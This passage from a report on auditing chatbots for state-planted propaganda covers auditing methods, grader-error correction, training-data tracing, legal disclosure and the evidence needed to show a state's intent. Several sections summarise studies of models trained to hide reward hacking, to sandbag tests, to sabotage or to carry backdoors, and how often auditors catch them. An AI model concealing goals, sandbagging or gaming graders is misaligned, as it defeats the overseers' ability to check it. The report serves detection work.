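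*Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) recommends the release date as a strict upper limit, apart from information that the developer adds later through the system prompt. The auditor can combine it with the search test:

| The chatbot repeats the claim | Claim appeared before training ended | Claim appeared after release |
|---|---|---|
| Only with search on | Probably a retrieved page | Almost certainly a retrieved page |
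| With search off too | The weights, a guess or agreement with the question | A guess, agreement with the question or the system prompt |

An auditor needs the release date of the exact model version that gave the answer. The date printed on a web page is weak evidence, because the page's owner can change it. A copy in a public archive at least proves that the page existed by the date it was archived.

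An auditor can also use dates to rule out a suspected campaign. Developers often keep older versions of a model available through an API, and anyone can keep a copy of an open-weight model. If, with search off, a version from before the Norvian campaign repeats the claims as often as the current one, the campaign did not cause those answers.

### Blocking suspect websites

A more selective test leaves search on but removes the suspect websites from the results. GDI tried this on Claude with a list of 191 sites. Those sites appeared in the search results for 30 of 34 matched answers without the list, and for only one with it. But the number of answers that agreed with the claim hardly differed (10 and 13 out of 34).

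GDI says these numbers are too small to show a difference, but they are also too small to show that blocking has no effect. If the answers in the two conditions were independent, the 95% interval for the nine-point gap would run from about 14 points in the opposite direction to 31 points in the observed direction. Reliably detecting a nine-point gap would take around 450 answers in each condition. Fewer might be enough if the answers were matched, depending on how closely each pair agrees.

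If agreement really did stay the same, the most likely reason is that other websites carried the same claims. When Tonneau and colleagues used a blocklist of known propaganda sites to find propaganda in search results, it caught only 35% of the pages that supported a Russian narrative. Of the 251 supporting pages it missed, 69% were on mainstream news, government, international organisation or fact-checking sites. One was a commentary in the German newspaper *taz* arguing that sanctions hurt Europe more than Russia. An auditor who blocks a list of sites therefore tests only whether those sites affect the model's answers, and would need to turn search off to test whether retrieval affects them at all.

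### Scoring the answers

Testing 400 claims in three languages, five times each with search on and five times with search off, produces 12,000 answers from each model. Few teams can read that many, so most would use another AI model to grade them, and the grader's mistakes would affect the results.

Tonneau and colleagues measured such mistakes in a similar task, grading web pages instead of chatbot answers. Trained coders judged whether each of 2,183 pages supported a particular Russian narrative and found that 388 did. GPT-5.4, the most accurate grader overall, found 69% of the supporting pages, and 73% of the pages it flagged were supportive. The smaller models mostly erred by flagging pages that discussed a narrative without endorsing it. A grader that made the same error would count "Norvia says it holds Ostrelka, but there is no evidence for this" as a repetition.

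GPT-5.4's total was nearly right all the same. Its figures imply that it flagged about 17% of the pages as propaganda, when the true share was 18%, because its misses and false alarms almost cancelled out. They would not cancel out if propaganda were rarer: if the true share were 4%, the same error rates would lead it to report about 8%.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, show how to correct for this. People label a sample of answers that the AI has also graded. The sample gives the grader's hit rate (the share of real repetitions it catches) and its false-alarm rate (the share of other answers it wrongly flags). The corrected rate is then:

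(reported rate − false-alarm rate) ÷ (hit rate − false-alarm rate)

In one of their examples, a fairly poor grader needed about 200 human-labelled answers to bring the uncertainty interval below ten percentage points. Labelling 200 answers is far less work than reading 12,000.

An auditor who adds a second AI grader still needs the human sample, because AI graders can make the same mistake. Suzgun and colleagues give this warning even though three AI graders all agreed on 94.7% of the answers in one of their tests.

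Human coders also disagree. When two of Tonneau and colleagues' coders had labelled the same page, a third had to settle 16% of cases. The figure was 25% for the claim that Russia's economy is stable despite sanctions, but 4% for the claim that the Ukrainian army is weak because it includes homosexuals. An auditor can avoid much of this disagreement by choosing concrete claims, such as that a village was captured on a given date.

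No grader in the study was best in every language, so the human-graded sample should include answers in each. Grading English translations instead of the originals made very little difference, so the auditor can translate all the answers into one language and hide which question produced each answer. Waight and colleagues did this when people compared Chinese and English answers.

### A worked example

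In this invented example, an auditor tests a chatbot on 200 false claims that Norvian state outlets promoted and 200 similar false claims that no state promoted. The auditor tests each claim five times and counts it as repeated if the chatbot presents it as true at least three times. The chatbot repeats 24 of the promoted claims and 8 of the others.

- Promoted claims: 24 ÷ 200 = 12%.
- Other claims: 8 ÷ 200 = 4%.
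- Difference: 8 percentage points.
- Standard error of the difference: √(0.12 × 0.88 ÷ 200 + 0.04 × 0.96 ÷ 200) ≈ 0.027, or 2.7 points.
- 95% interval: 8 ± 1.96 × 2.7, or about 2.7 to 13.3 points.

The interval excludes zero, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the gap. This is evidence that the chatbot repeats promoted claims more often than similar unpromoted ones. The size of the gap is much less certain, since the data are compatible with both three points and thirteen.

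Counting each of the five answers to a claim separately would give 1,000 answers per group and narrow the interval to about 5.6 to 10.4 points. As with NewsGuard's 450 answers, that interval would be too narrow if answers to the same claim tend to agree. If the 200 claims came from only forty news stories, the auditor should calculate the uncertainty from the stories instead of the claims. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, similarly advises matching the unit of analysis to the design of the test.

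Grading errors could matter more than chance. Suppose an AI grader produced the 12% and 4% rates, and people check its grades and find a hit rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 3%. The corrected rates are 10.3% and 1.1%, so the gap grows to about nine points. But if answers about Norvian propaganda confuse the grader more easily, and its false-alarm rate on them is 10%, the corrected rate for promoted claims is only 2.5% and the gap shrinks to 1.4 points. A slightly higher false-alarm rate on those answers would reverse the gap.

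Fiedler found such a reversal in real data, where a correction that assumed the grader was equally accurate on two models made the better model look worse. The auditor therefore needs separate human-graded samples for the promoted and unpromoted claims.

Even perfect grading would not show that promotion caused the repetition, because the two groups of claims may differ in other ways. For example, Norvia may mostly promote claims about places reporters cannot reach, where chatbots would make more mistakes anyway. The auditor can reduce this problem by matching the claims on subject, age and amount of reliable coverage.

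If nobody had ever published the other 200 claims, the gap might exist only because the Norvian ones were online. A fairer comparison would use false rumours that private individuals had spread across a similar number of pages. An auditor who had asked about a claim before Norvia began promoting it could run a better test by asking the same model version again afterwards, with search on.

An auditor cannot establish Norvia's intent from any such comparison, because the chatbot could repeat the same 24 claims whether Norvia had published them for its own citizens or for crawlers.

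## What can an auditor learn from the training data and the weights?

An auditor who questions a chatbot can learn that it repeats a claim, but usually not how the claim got into the model. A search of the training data can show whether the claim appears there. Experiments with the weights can show which stage of training produced a behaviour, and occasionally which part of the model controls it. None of these methods can show why someone published the text containing the claim.

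Few outsiders have access to both a model's training data and its weights. Fully open models such as OLMo 3 come with both, but far fewer people use them than use Qwen or Llama, which come with only the weights, or ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, which come with neither.

### Searching the training text

An auditor can search a training corpus for documents that match text known to come from a state. Waight and colleagues searched CulturaX this way. Ceron and colleagues cite search tools for other open datasets, including the one used to train the open model BLOOM.

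To check the claim about Ostrelka, an auditor would search the training data for the village's name in every likely spelling and language, then read the results. Suppose 400 documents mention the village, of which 310 say Norvia captured it, 50 deny this and 40 mention it for other reasons. These counts are more informative than the number of copies of any one press release because they cover every document from which the model could have learned about the village. If a complete search finds no version of the claim, the model probably guessed it or got it from a retrieved page or an instruction.

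The search shows only that the text was present. A model trained on those 310 documents might still give the right answer. Searches for exact wording also miss translations and paraphrases, and they count pages that quote a claim to rebut it.

An auditor can't rely on a random sample to find rare text. Ceron and colleagues analysed about 474,000 documents from OLMo 3's main pretraining dataset, which is easily enough to measure a political slant that appears in several per cent of documents. But if someone had planted 250 pages among five billion, about 39 in 40 random samples of 500,000 pages would contain none of them.

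An auditor could use the web addresses stored with the documents to count pages from known Pravda sites, although this would miss copies on other sites. Ceron and colleagues used web addresses in a similar way to check their results without relying on an AI classifier, by counting articles from news outlets whose political leaning was already known.

### What a memorisation test can show

When the training data is secret, an auditor can use memorisation tests instead. A successful test does not identify which copy of a passage the model was trained on. DFRLab's audit had this problem with an RT article.

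A short calculation shows how little a failure is worth. Suppose a model completes 7% of the phrases it was trained on, which is within the range of completion rates that Waight and colleagues found for Chinese state media, and correctly guesses 0.5% of those it never saw. An auditor who starts out thinking it equally likely that a phrase was or wasn't in the training data should then update as follows:

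- After a success: 0.07 ÷ (0.07 + 0.005) ≈ 93% likely that it was.
- After a failure: 0.93 ÷ (0.93 + 0.995) ≈ 48% likely that it was.

One failure barely changes the auditor's estimate. If the auditor tested fifty phrases from the same website and the model failed to complete any of them, the probability that the site was in the data would fall to about 3%, provided the tests were independent and the 7% rate applied to that site. The auditor can't safely assume either. Models mostly memorise text that they saw many times, so the completion rate for pages that appeared once may hardly exceed the guessing rate, in which case the auditor would learn almost nothing from fifty failures.

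The guessing rate is easier to measure, because the auditor can run the same test on articles the outlet published after the model's release, which the model cannot have seen in training.

### Tracing an answer to its sources

Data attribution means trying to identify the training documents responsible for a particular answer. The simplest method is to search for documents that share long passages with the answer. This is quick once someone has indexed the dataset, but a matching document may have had no influence on the answer.

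More ambitious methods also use the weights. The auditor supplies an answer and a set of training documents. For each document, the method calculates how training on it would change the weights and whether that change would make the answer more likely. The resulting score estimates how much the document contributed to the answer.

The calculation for one document takes about as much computing as training on it once, so scoring an entire pretraining dataset would take roughly as much computing as training the model. Auditors therefore have to choose a shortlist of documents first, and may leave out the ones that mattered.

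The scores are also approximate. They are calculated as if removing a document would make only a tiny change to the finished model, but in training each document also affects what the model learns from later ones. If two hundred websites carry the same report about Ostrelka, removing any one copy would change almost nothing, so each can get a low score even though together they produced the answer.

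In a 2022 paper, Akyürek and colleagues tested two families of attribution methods on factual statements. Both were worse at finding the documents that stated the fact than an ordinary keyword search, which did not use the model. Newer methods may well do better, but an auditor who wants to blame a particular website should not rely on an attribution score alone.

### Retraining without the suspect text

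The most direct way to test whether the suspect documents caused the claim about Ostrelka is to retrain the model without them and ask both versions the same questions. If the retrained model no longer makes the claim, those documents were responsible for it.

The cost depends on the model's size. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token of text, by a common rule of thumb. The estimates below assume a chip that performs 400 trillion useful operations per second and rents for two dollars an hour.

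| Model | Training text | Chip-hours | Cost of one run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 billion parameters | 260 billion tokens | About 14,000 | About $28,000 |
| 400 billion parameters | 15 trillion tokens | About 25 million | About $50 million |

The model in the first row is about the size of the largest ones that Souly and colleagues trained. An auditor would also need more than one run per version, because two models trained on the same text can give different answers by chance. Five runs with the suspect documents and five without would cost about $280,000 for the small model and half a billion dollars for the large one.

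Researchers therefore test small models or train a finished model further, as Waight and colleagues did when they added scripted Chinese news to Llama. Both methods provide evidence of cause, but only for the model in the experiment. The auditor also has to find all the text that should be removed from the training data, including copies on unofficial websites, where most of the state wording in CulturaX was.

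### Before and after post-training

Developers can save copies of a model at each stage of training, and some publish them. An auditor can ask each copy the same questions to find the stage at which a behaviour appeared. If the model already describes Ostrelka as captured before post-training, the claim came from the pretraining text or was a guess. If only the finished model describes it that way, the auditor should look at the developer's example answers and grading.

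Ceron and colleagues could make this comparison for OLMo 3, which was already slanted before post-training. On five of the eight issues they studied, the data for the first stage of post-training leaned the same way as the pretraining data, but more strongly, so post-training seems to have reinforced the slant.

The comparison is difficult because a model without post-training may continue a question with more questions instead of answering it. Pythia, one of the models in the study, gave so many unusable answers that the researchers could not tell whether its positions were related to its training data. If a model's positions appear to change between stages, post-training may also only have taught it to state clearly what it had already learned.

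Post-training can also hide information. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues, 2026) studied Alibaba's Qwen3 models, which often give false answers about subjects such as the Tiananmen protests but occasionally answer the same questions correctly. The models became more truthful when the researchers had them continue a document instead of replying as an assistant, or trained them further to be honest on unrelated subjects. No technique removed every false answer.

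These results help to show whether a model lacks facts or suppresses them. A model that had read only the official account could not supply the facts missing from it, however the researchers asked. Qwen3 sometimes can, so a shortage of independent text does not fully explain its false answers, and later training is a more likely explanation. Casademunt and colleagues used American models to establish which facts were true, so the test would miss any errors those models share.

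They also noticed that a Llama model distilled from DeepSeek's R1 gave far fewer false answers than R1. They suggest this may be because the original Llama model was uncensored. This explanation fits CTGT's result with a smaller model trained on DeepSeek's text.

### Can auditors find a behaviour that somebody has hidden?

In the studies so far, the auditors knew what they were looking for. Researchers have also set up games in which one team trains a secret behaviour into a model and another team has to discover it.

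In a 2025 study from Anthropic, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to exploit flaws in the automated graders that developers use in training, and to hide this. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of four auditing teams uncovered the objective. Those three had access to the model's weights and training data, while the fourth could only send it questions.

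That result seems to show that auditors need inside access, but it came from one model and one losing team. Sheshadri and colleagues tested 56 versions of Llama 3.3. They gave each model one of fourteen hidden behaviours and trained it not to confess. One behaviour was a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests in discussions of policy. An AI agent, rather than a human team, questioned each model and then made ten guesses about what was wrong with it. A run counted as a success if any guess was right.

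The agent could always chat with the model. The researchers then added one tool at a time:

| What the agent had | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Chat only | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus a helper that has the model continue many varied documents | 58.0% |
| Chat, plus a helper that has the model write the user's messages | 53.2% |
| Chat, plus a helper that supplies the first words of the model's answers | 51.6% |
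| Chat, plus changes to the model's internal activity meant to make it honest | 22.3% |

The three best tools used only text going into and out of the model, but they required closer control of that text than many commercial chatbots give outsiders. Tools that inspected the model's internals helped with some of the easier models, but did slightly worse than chat alone on models trained more strongly against confessing. One reason was that models whose activity the researchers had pushed towards honesty often admitted to faults they did not have, and the agent wasted time on these false leads.

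The agent's success varied greatly with how a model had learned its hidden behaviour. Some models had learned from 40,000 documents describing the behaviour, and others from example conversations in which an assistant displayed it. Averaged across the tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of runs on the easiest group, which had learned from documents, and in 22.2% on the hardest, which had learned from conversations. A developer can supply conversations, while an outsider who plants text on the web can supply only documents. The gap is weak evidence that developer-side control is harder to uncover, because the documents in the experiment openly described the model's hidden behaviour, and a Norvian article about Ostrelka would not describe how a chatbot behaves.

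There are other reasons not to apply the percentages to a real audit of foreign influence. Sheshadri and colleagues give no separate figure in their discussion for the models with a preference for Russia, and they had used some of those models while adjusting their tools. All 56 models also had a hidden behavior, so the test could not measure how often an auditor would wrongly report one in a model that had none.

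In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), one team at the UK AI Security Institute and its partners prepared five models. Two of them sandbagged, meaning they deliberately did badly on tests of ability. The other three were innocent but had odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, that were meant to arouse suspicion.

The auditors spent 160 hours on the five models, with access to the models' internal activity. They classified one correctly, missing one of the two sandbaggers and wrongly flagging all three models that were not sandbagging. With another 80 hours and permission to train the models, they classified two correctly. Training on a single worked example of the test restored both sandbaggers' full performance, but similar training sometimes improved the other models too, so an improvement did not prove that a model had been sandbagging.

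Those false accusations are the most worrying result for an audit of state influence. A model can have strange habits for many reasons, and an auditor who expects to find Norvian interference may take any strange habit as confirmation. But five models and one team of auditors are too few to estimate an error rate, and the models' makers were trying hard to mislead the auditors.

Auditors did better against models that had not been trained to conceal their sabotage. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) gave a person and an automated agent five models to examine. The person and the agent identified all three that Anthropic's researchers had trained to sabotage the company, and flagged neither of the two harmless ones. A government that was careless about detection might be caught in the same way, but auditing a careful government's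 model would be closer to the sandbagging game.

Auditing is also limited in principle. *Unelicitable Backdoors in Language Models*, a paper listed by MATS, which trains AI safety researchers, shows that some planted behaviours can escape any practical test.

### Comparing the internals of Chinese and American models

A model processing text computes a set of internal numbers, called activations, for each word. An auditor with the weights can record these activations and look for patterns that accompany a certain kind of answer.

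In *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) compared Alibaba's Qwen3-8B and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B in this way. They ran the same web pages and chats through both models and recorded about 100 million matching pairs of activations. They then trained a crosscoder, a program that describes these activations as combinations of simpler patterns called features. They reserved some features for Qwen only and some for Llama only, to make differences between the models easier to find.

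One feature found only in Qwen was tied to agreement with the Chinese Communist Party. Qwen normally refused a question about Tiananmen Square. When the researchers strengthened the feature, the model produced something like propaganda, and weakening it made the answer more truthful. The same adjustment had almost no effect on Llama. Strengthening the feature also made Qwen bring the Party into answers about other countries. CEIAS found Chinese models doing much the same without any such adjustment.

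Llama had its own feature for American exceptionalism. Strengthening it turned a balanced answer into a firm assertion of American superiority, but weakening it had no clear effect.

These experiments are better evidence than a correlation, because the researchers changed the feature and saw the answers change. When they repeated the analysis, the Party feature appeared in every run and the American one in four out of five. In a separate comparison with an OpenAI model, they found a similar Party feature in a small DeepSeek model, DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B. But the DeepSeek model is built on Qwen, as its name indicates, so it may have inherited the feature.

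Jiralerspong and Bricken report that most of the features the method assigned to one model did not correspond to any meaningful difference in behaviour, and they recommend using it as a first screening, followed by other tests. Earlier research had also led them to expect political features, so an auditor who didn't know what to look for might have missed those features.

The researchers don't claim to know where the features came from. The Party feature could result from training to pass China's official test, from the Chinese text that Qwen learned from, or from both. Llama's feature is a reason for caution, since Meta could have ended up with a model that can praise America without any order from the US government. To find out where the Party feature came from, someone would have to look for it in copies of Qwen from before and after post-training.

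### Putting internal activity into words

Features still need interpretation, and a newer method is meant to produce readable text directly. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a model to describe an activation in words and another to reconstruct the activation from the description alone. A closer reconstruction means the description carried more information about the activation.

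Anthropic used this method on an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 that sometimes answered English questions in Russian. The descriptions suggested that the model was treating the user as a native Russian speaker, which led the researchers to faulty training data. Somebody had translated the questions into English but left the answers in the original language. Similar errors had occurred in Chinese, Korean, Arabic and Spanish. An outsider who saw only the Russian answers might have suspected Russian interference.

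The method also helped audit the model from Anthropic's 2025 auditing game. AI agents that could read the descriptions found the cause of the model's behaviour more often than agents with other tools. Unlike earlier automated attempts, they could do so without seeing the training data. This makes the method useful for most open-weight models, which are released without that data.

The descriptions can contain invented details. For a passage about a historical dynasty, a description might name a king whom the passage never mentions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the general theme is usually right even when the details are wrong, and that a detail is more trustworthy if it recurs in the descriptions for several neighbouring words. If a description mentioned "Norvian defence ministry sources", an auditor would have a reason to search for such a source, but the description would be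 poor evidence that one existed.

Anthropic now uses such tools in its safety work, but its interpretability team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be the main safeguard. Lindsey explained in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that the team had moved from trying to understand models completely to work that could improve safety within about 6 to 18 months. One reason is that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so people who read only the text will miss more. Google DeepMind's team had described a similar change a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

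### Records that would help

A developer with good records could settle some of these questions without interpreting the weights. The most useful would be a provenance record for each training document, giving its web address, its collection date, the filters it passed and the training runs that used it. An auditor with a list of Norvian sites could then look up which pages were used to train the model. If the developer also calculated a digital fingerprint of each document when collecting it, the auditor could detect any later change to the text.

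Training logs could include the order in which the model saw the data, copies of the model from different stages, and the names of anyone who added or changed post-training examples. If an employee had inserted the claim about Ostrelka, an auditor might identify them from the logs, as long as that employee could not edit them.

Signed weights let an auditor check whether a model has changed since its developer signed it. The developer calculates a cryptographic signature from the file of weights, and anyone who downloads the file can check that it matches the signature. This would keep an auditor from blaming Alibaba for something that a third party had added to a copy of Qwen. It would not show that the original training was neutral, since a developer can also sign a slanted model.

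None of these records is normally public, but the EU's AI Act requires some disclosure. Under Article 53, developers of general-purpose models sold or released in the EU must publish a summary of their training content, wherever they are based. The rule also covers free open-weight models. Developers have until August 2027 to comply for models released before August 2025.

The European Commission's template for the summary covers both pretraining and post-training. Developers have to name the large public datasets they used and list the websites that supplied the most text, generally the top 10% of the domains they scraped. A site with 40,000 pages in the data would almost certainly be on that list, because most websites contribute very little. But if a contractor spread one claim across two hundred tiny sites, those sites could easily be missing from it. The template also leaves out pages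 that a chatbot retrieves while answering, and most of the propaganda in the audits seems to have reached users through such pages.

The Act separately requires developers to keep technical documentation on where their data came from and how they selected it, although many free open-weight models are exempt from this requirement. The EU's AI Office and national authorities can ask to see the documentation, but an independent auditor has no right to it.

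## What would prove that a state intended it?

With complete training records, an auditor could trace the claim about Ostrelka to a particular Norvian website and still not know why anyone had published it there. The accusation that Norvia planted a lie in a chatbot combines five claims, and each needs its own evidence:

1. The statement is false, and its author knew it. A military log that put the nearest Norvian soldier ten kilometres from the village would show this, provided the author had seen it.
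2. A state directed the work or paid for it. The usual evidence is contracts, payments and messages from officials.
3. AI models were a target. The evidence could be a plan, an admission, or a feature of the website that is useful only for reaching models.
4. The text caused the model's answer. Saved search results can show this for a retrieved page, but for the weights it takes an experiment.
5. The state wanted the effect abroad. Norvia might have written the announcement for its own soldiers' families and never thought about foreigners.

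Wanting to influence other countries is different from targeting AI models. The Pravda network publishes for foreign countries, whether or not its operators care about chatbots. China's rules apply directly to AI models, but only to services offered in China.

### The main cases

| Case | Known falsehood | State direction or money | AI models a target | Text caused an answer | Effect abroad wanted |
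|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pravda network | Many false claims, mostly copied from others | Probable, but no public contract | Inferred from empty websites | Yes, in a few retrieved answers | Probable |
| Social Design Agency | Yes, in a plan to invent crimes | Strong evidence | Yes, in a leaked plan | No evidence | Yes |
| Clock Tower X | Disputed | Yes, in public filings | Yes, in its contract | Tests disagree | Yes |
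| Hanover Institute | No evidence | Yes, in public filings | Strong inference | Probable, in a few retrieved answers | Yes |
| Chinese state media | Varies by article | Yes | No evidence | Yes for Llama, probable for commercial models | Mostly not, except in outlets for foreigners |
| DeepSeek | Some false answers, but unclear who knew | Yes, through general rules | Yes, by law | Training did, but the state's share is unclear | No evidence |

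The Social Design Agency comes closest to meeting all five, partly because of its leaked plan. *Projects 2026*, the Khodorkovsky blog's translation of that plan, sets the same monthly quota for "training" AI platforms on the Armenian encyclopedia as on the German one. A separate proposal for the Armenian site called for inventing crimes by a politician. Together, the two documents amount to a plan to feed AI models claims that the planners knew were false. However, no single published document contains both parts, and nobody has found a chatbot answer that came from either encyclopedia.

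For the Pravda network, the weakest part of the case is still the evidence that it targets AI. In July 2025, the EU sanctioned TigerWeb and its head, Yevgeny Shevchenko. According to the EEAS, the EU's diplomatic service, the firm had spread pro-Russian content aimed at several Western countries, including France. These sanctions apply to people and firms tied to the Russian government's actions, so officials presumably had some evidence of such a tie. But the reason they gave concerns Western audiences, not chatbots.

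The case that the Hanover Institute targets AI is now stronger than its website alone suggests. The Guardian found that the site at first carried another company's standard file for AI systems to read. That company, Res, helps businesses get cited by ChatGPT and other chatbots. Its founder, Hai Tran, registered in July 2026 as Piro's subcontractor on the Israeli account. The filings do not show that Tran worked on Hanover, as the Jerusalem Post points out. But whoever built the site was almost certainly using Tran's product.

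There is much less reason to think that Hanover knowingly publishes false claims. The institute sometimes contradicts the Israeli government, according to Responsible Statecraft's *Israel creates fake think tank in likely attempt to dupe AI chatbots* (2026). One of its reports calls foreign funding of universities a weak explanation for antisemitic incidents, an explanation that Benjamin Netanyahu has promoted. Such findings are some evidence that the site is not entirely made up of planted claims, though a propagandist might include them to look credible.

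### Why a chatbot's answers barely change the odds

The answers auditors collect are poor evidence of intent because planting and composition bias produce the same answers.

Before testing anything, an investigator thinks there is a 20% chance that someone planted the claim about Ostrelka and an 80% chance that composition bias explains it. The odds of planting are 1 to 4, or 0.25. The investigator then uses Bayes' rule to update these odds, multiplying them by how many times more likely the new evidence is under planting than under composition bias.

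First, an audit finds that the chatbot repeats the claim in Norvian but rarely in English. The investigator would expect this result 60% of the time if someone had planted the claim and 50% of the time if nobody had, because Norvian newspapers carry the same sentence as the contractor's websites.

- Odds after the audit: 0.25 × (0.60 ÷ 0.50) = 0.30, or a 23% chance of planting.

Then a leaked document turns up in which a Norvian contractor sets a monthly quota for getting the claim into chatbots. Most plans never leak, so the investigator expects such a document in only 10% of cases where the claim was planted. The investigator also expects one in 0.2% of cases where it wasn't planted, perhaps because someone forged it.

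- Odds after the document: 0.30 × (0.10 ÷ 0.002) = 15, or a 94% chance of planting.

The audit raised the probability by three percentage points and the document by seventy-one.

If no document had leaked, the probability would have fallen only from 23% to 21%, because the investigator did not expect a leak. The lack of a public contract for the Pravda network is therefore weak evidence that no contract exists.

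Good answers don't show that a state is innocent either. Reporters and NewsGuard researchers wrote thirty questions based on recent false narratives from China, Iran and Russia for NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), and the chatbots did surprisingly well. Any of those governments could still have tried to plant false claims in the chatbots and failed.

By the same arithmetic, a feature that is about as common on innocent websites as on guilty ones does not change the odds that the targeting was deliberate. Some technical evidence is weak for this reason. Miller's study for Demos, for instance, took the websites' no-limit setting for crawlers as a strong sign of deliberate targeting. flyingpenguin's *Haversack of RAG*, a hostile but useful critique, objects that a common plugin adds this setting by default and that Demos's own web page has it too. Insurance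 Journal's reprint of Baker and Bengani's article about the Russian leak also has the setting.

A chatbot's answer can sometimes be strong evidence of where it got a claim. If it repeated a misspelling of Ostrelka that appeared only on the contractor's sites, those sites would almost certainly be the source. The investigator would still have to find out why the contractor published the sites.

### How far can anyone trust a leak?

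The 94% in the example depends heavily on the 0.2% chance of seeing such a document when nobody planted anything. Contractors write ambitious plans to win money and probably never carry out many of them. If this practice raises that chance from 0.2% to 2%, the final probability falls from 94% to 60%.

The Social Design Agency gives good reason to worry about this. Disinformation historian Thomas Rid studied an earlier leak of about 3,000 of its files, which an anonymous source gave to the German newspaper Süddeutsche Zeitung and the Estonian outlet Delfi in August 2024. In the podcast *Making Sense of the Doppelganger Disinformation Operation, with Thomas Rid* (Jurecic, Rid and Patja, 2024), he describes reports the staff apparently compiled to impress the Kremlin. One spreadsheet listed 163 press reports about the agency's work. A promotional video for the presidential administration began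 with "Doppelgänger", the name Western researchers had given the agency's best-known campaign.

Rid also found that the agency claimed credit for other people's statements without good evidence. He concluded that such a claim, even in an internal document, did not prove that the agency had done anything.

This is a bigger problem for the agency's reported results than for its aims. Baker and Bengani quote its claim that a false story about Volodymyr Zelensky buying his mother two apartments in Dubai got 86 million views. By the agency's own count, 10 million of these came from its contractors' posts, and it had an obvious incentive to take credit for the rest. It had less to gain from inventing an interest in chatbots, because the client can check whether it meets a monthly quota. Still, AI was fashionable by 2026, and the agency may have included it in the plan for that reason, as many companies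 did.

A source can also mislead by choosing which genuine files to leak, for example by including a proposal but leaving out the message in which the client rejected it. Rid noticed that someone seemed to have removed information about American victims, such as news organisations whose websites the agency had copied. He speculated that an American intelligence service might do this, but said he could not identify the source with even moderate confidence.

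The 2024 leak did pass one difficult test. Its contents overlapped with exhibits that the US Justice Department published in early September, but the journalists had the files by 21 August, so the source could not have copied the overlapping material from the published exhibits.

The 2026 leak has less support of this kind. In one leaked chat from December 2024, someone asks why the agency's head took notes at closed meetings. That fits the Justice Department's exhibits, which mention such notes, but a forger could have read the exhibits by then. Bloomberg's check of old internet records is better evidence because such records are hard to falsify, but it does not show that anyone carried out the AI plan.

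Comparing the leaks gives a rough idea of when the agency became interested in AI models as a target. Rid found only one mention of AI in the 2024 files, an instruction to have a chatbot redo memes in the style of Monet, Gauguin and other painters. If the source withheld nothing relevant, the agency began planning to influence chatbots only after mid-2024.

An investigator also has to avoid counting the same leak twice. In November 2026, the EU put the agency and 24 of its employees on its sanctions list for Russian destabilisation. According to The Insider (2026), the decision describes campaigns that the presidential administration finances and controls. *EU sanctions pro-Russia hackers, two dozen staff at Kremlin disinformation contractor* (Martin, 2026) adds that the EU accuses the agency of creating Wikipedia-style platforms and says its major operations need Sergei Kiriyenko's approval.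 The decision strongly confirms the leak if the EU relied on its own intelligence, but adds little if it relied on the leaked files. It is unclear which it did.

### Contracts, registrations and admissions

Public filings do not depend on an anonymous source. Piro co-founder Daniel Rosenberg signed the U.S. Department of Justice's *Exhibit A to Registration Statement* (2026) under penalty of perjury. The form lists Piro's client as LaPam, Israel's government advertising agency, and names the two officials Piro deals with, but it does not mention AI.

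The attached work order is for a $900,000 "Digital Storytelling Pilot", but $400,000 of that is for making videos, so the full amount can't be treated as the price of influencing chatbots. The Jerusalem Post describes a second order that seems a better fit, for $100,000 of "accurate, substantiated, and accessible content". It is dated 20 July 2026, two days before Tran registered and less than three weeks before Hanover began publishing. The filings do not link the order to Hanover, and they show what Israel agreed to pay, not what it paid.

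Clock Tower X's contract explicitly includes AI. The Washington Examiner's *Israel funds front websites* reports that the firm's owner, Brad Parscale, acknowledged using eleven websites to influence search engines and chatbots, including ChatGPT and Claude. He denies spreading falsehoods and says the sites correct false claims by Iran. Each site carries a statement that the firm runs it on Israel's behalf.

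Even so, a contract and an admission show only what the contractor was trying to do. The newspaper's reporters could not get ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude to cite any of the sites. Drop Site's *Israel Is Paying Millions to Train AI Chatbots* (2026) reached the opposite conclusion, relying on disinformation experts who reviewed its analysis of chatbot answers and training data. Responsible Statecraft summarized the finding as Microsoft Copilot and Google Gemini in particular having been "successfully trained" on the sites. That is a strong claim about companies that keep their training data secret. Showing that a chatbot retrieves a page is easier. The two investigations may also have asked different questions at different times.

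Results for the Hanover Institute are also mixed. ChatGPT cited it in Politico's tests, and Perplexity relied on it heavily when The Jerusalem Post asked whether Israel's army was the most moral in the world. Claude and Gemini did not cite it. These tests show that some chatbots can find the site, but nobody has compared their answers with what they would have written without it.

An admission is most convincing when it goes against the speaker's interests. Parscale, like Dougan in Moscow, had services to sell, so his statements were also advertisements. His team told Axios that it was "seeing success" with AI systems but declined to provide data. His statement about his aim is more reliable than this claim of success because it matches a contract he had already signed.

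### Two cases in which the cause was ambiguous

The Grok incident of May 2025 shows how easily an investigator could accuse the wrong party. Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa two days after the first white South Africans arrived in the United States under President Trump's new refugee policy. Musk, who owned xAI, was working for the government at the time. Someone who had only Grok's answers and the dates could have made a plausible case that the US government was responsible.

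No public evidence suggests that a government was involved. xAI's statement about the altered prompt settled what had caused the answers, because only xAI could see the prompt. But the company did not publicly name the person who changed it or give a motive. Calling the change unauthorised also suited xAI, since this moved the blame from the company to one individual.

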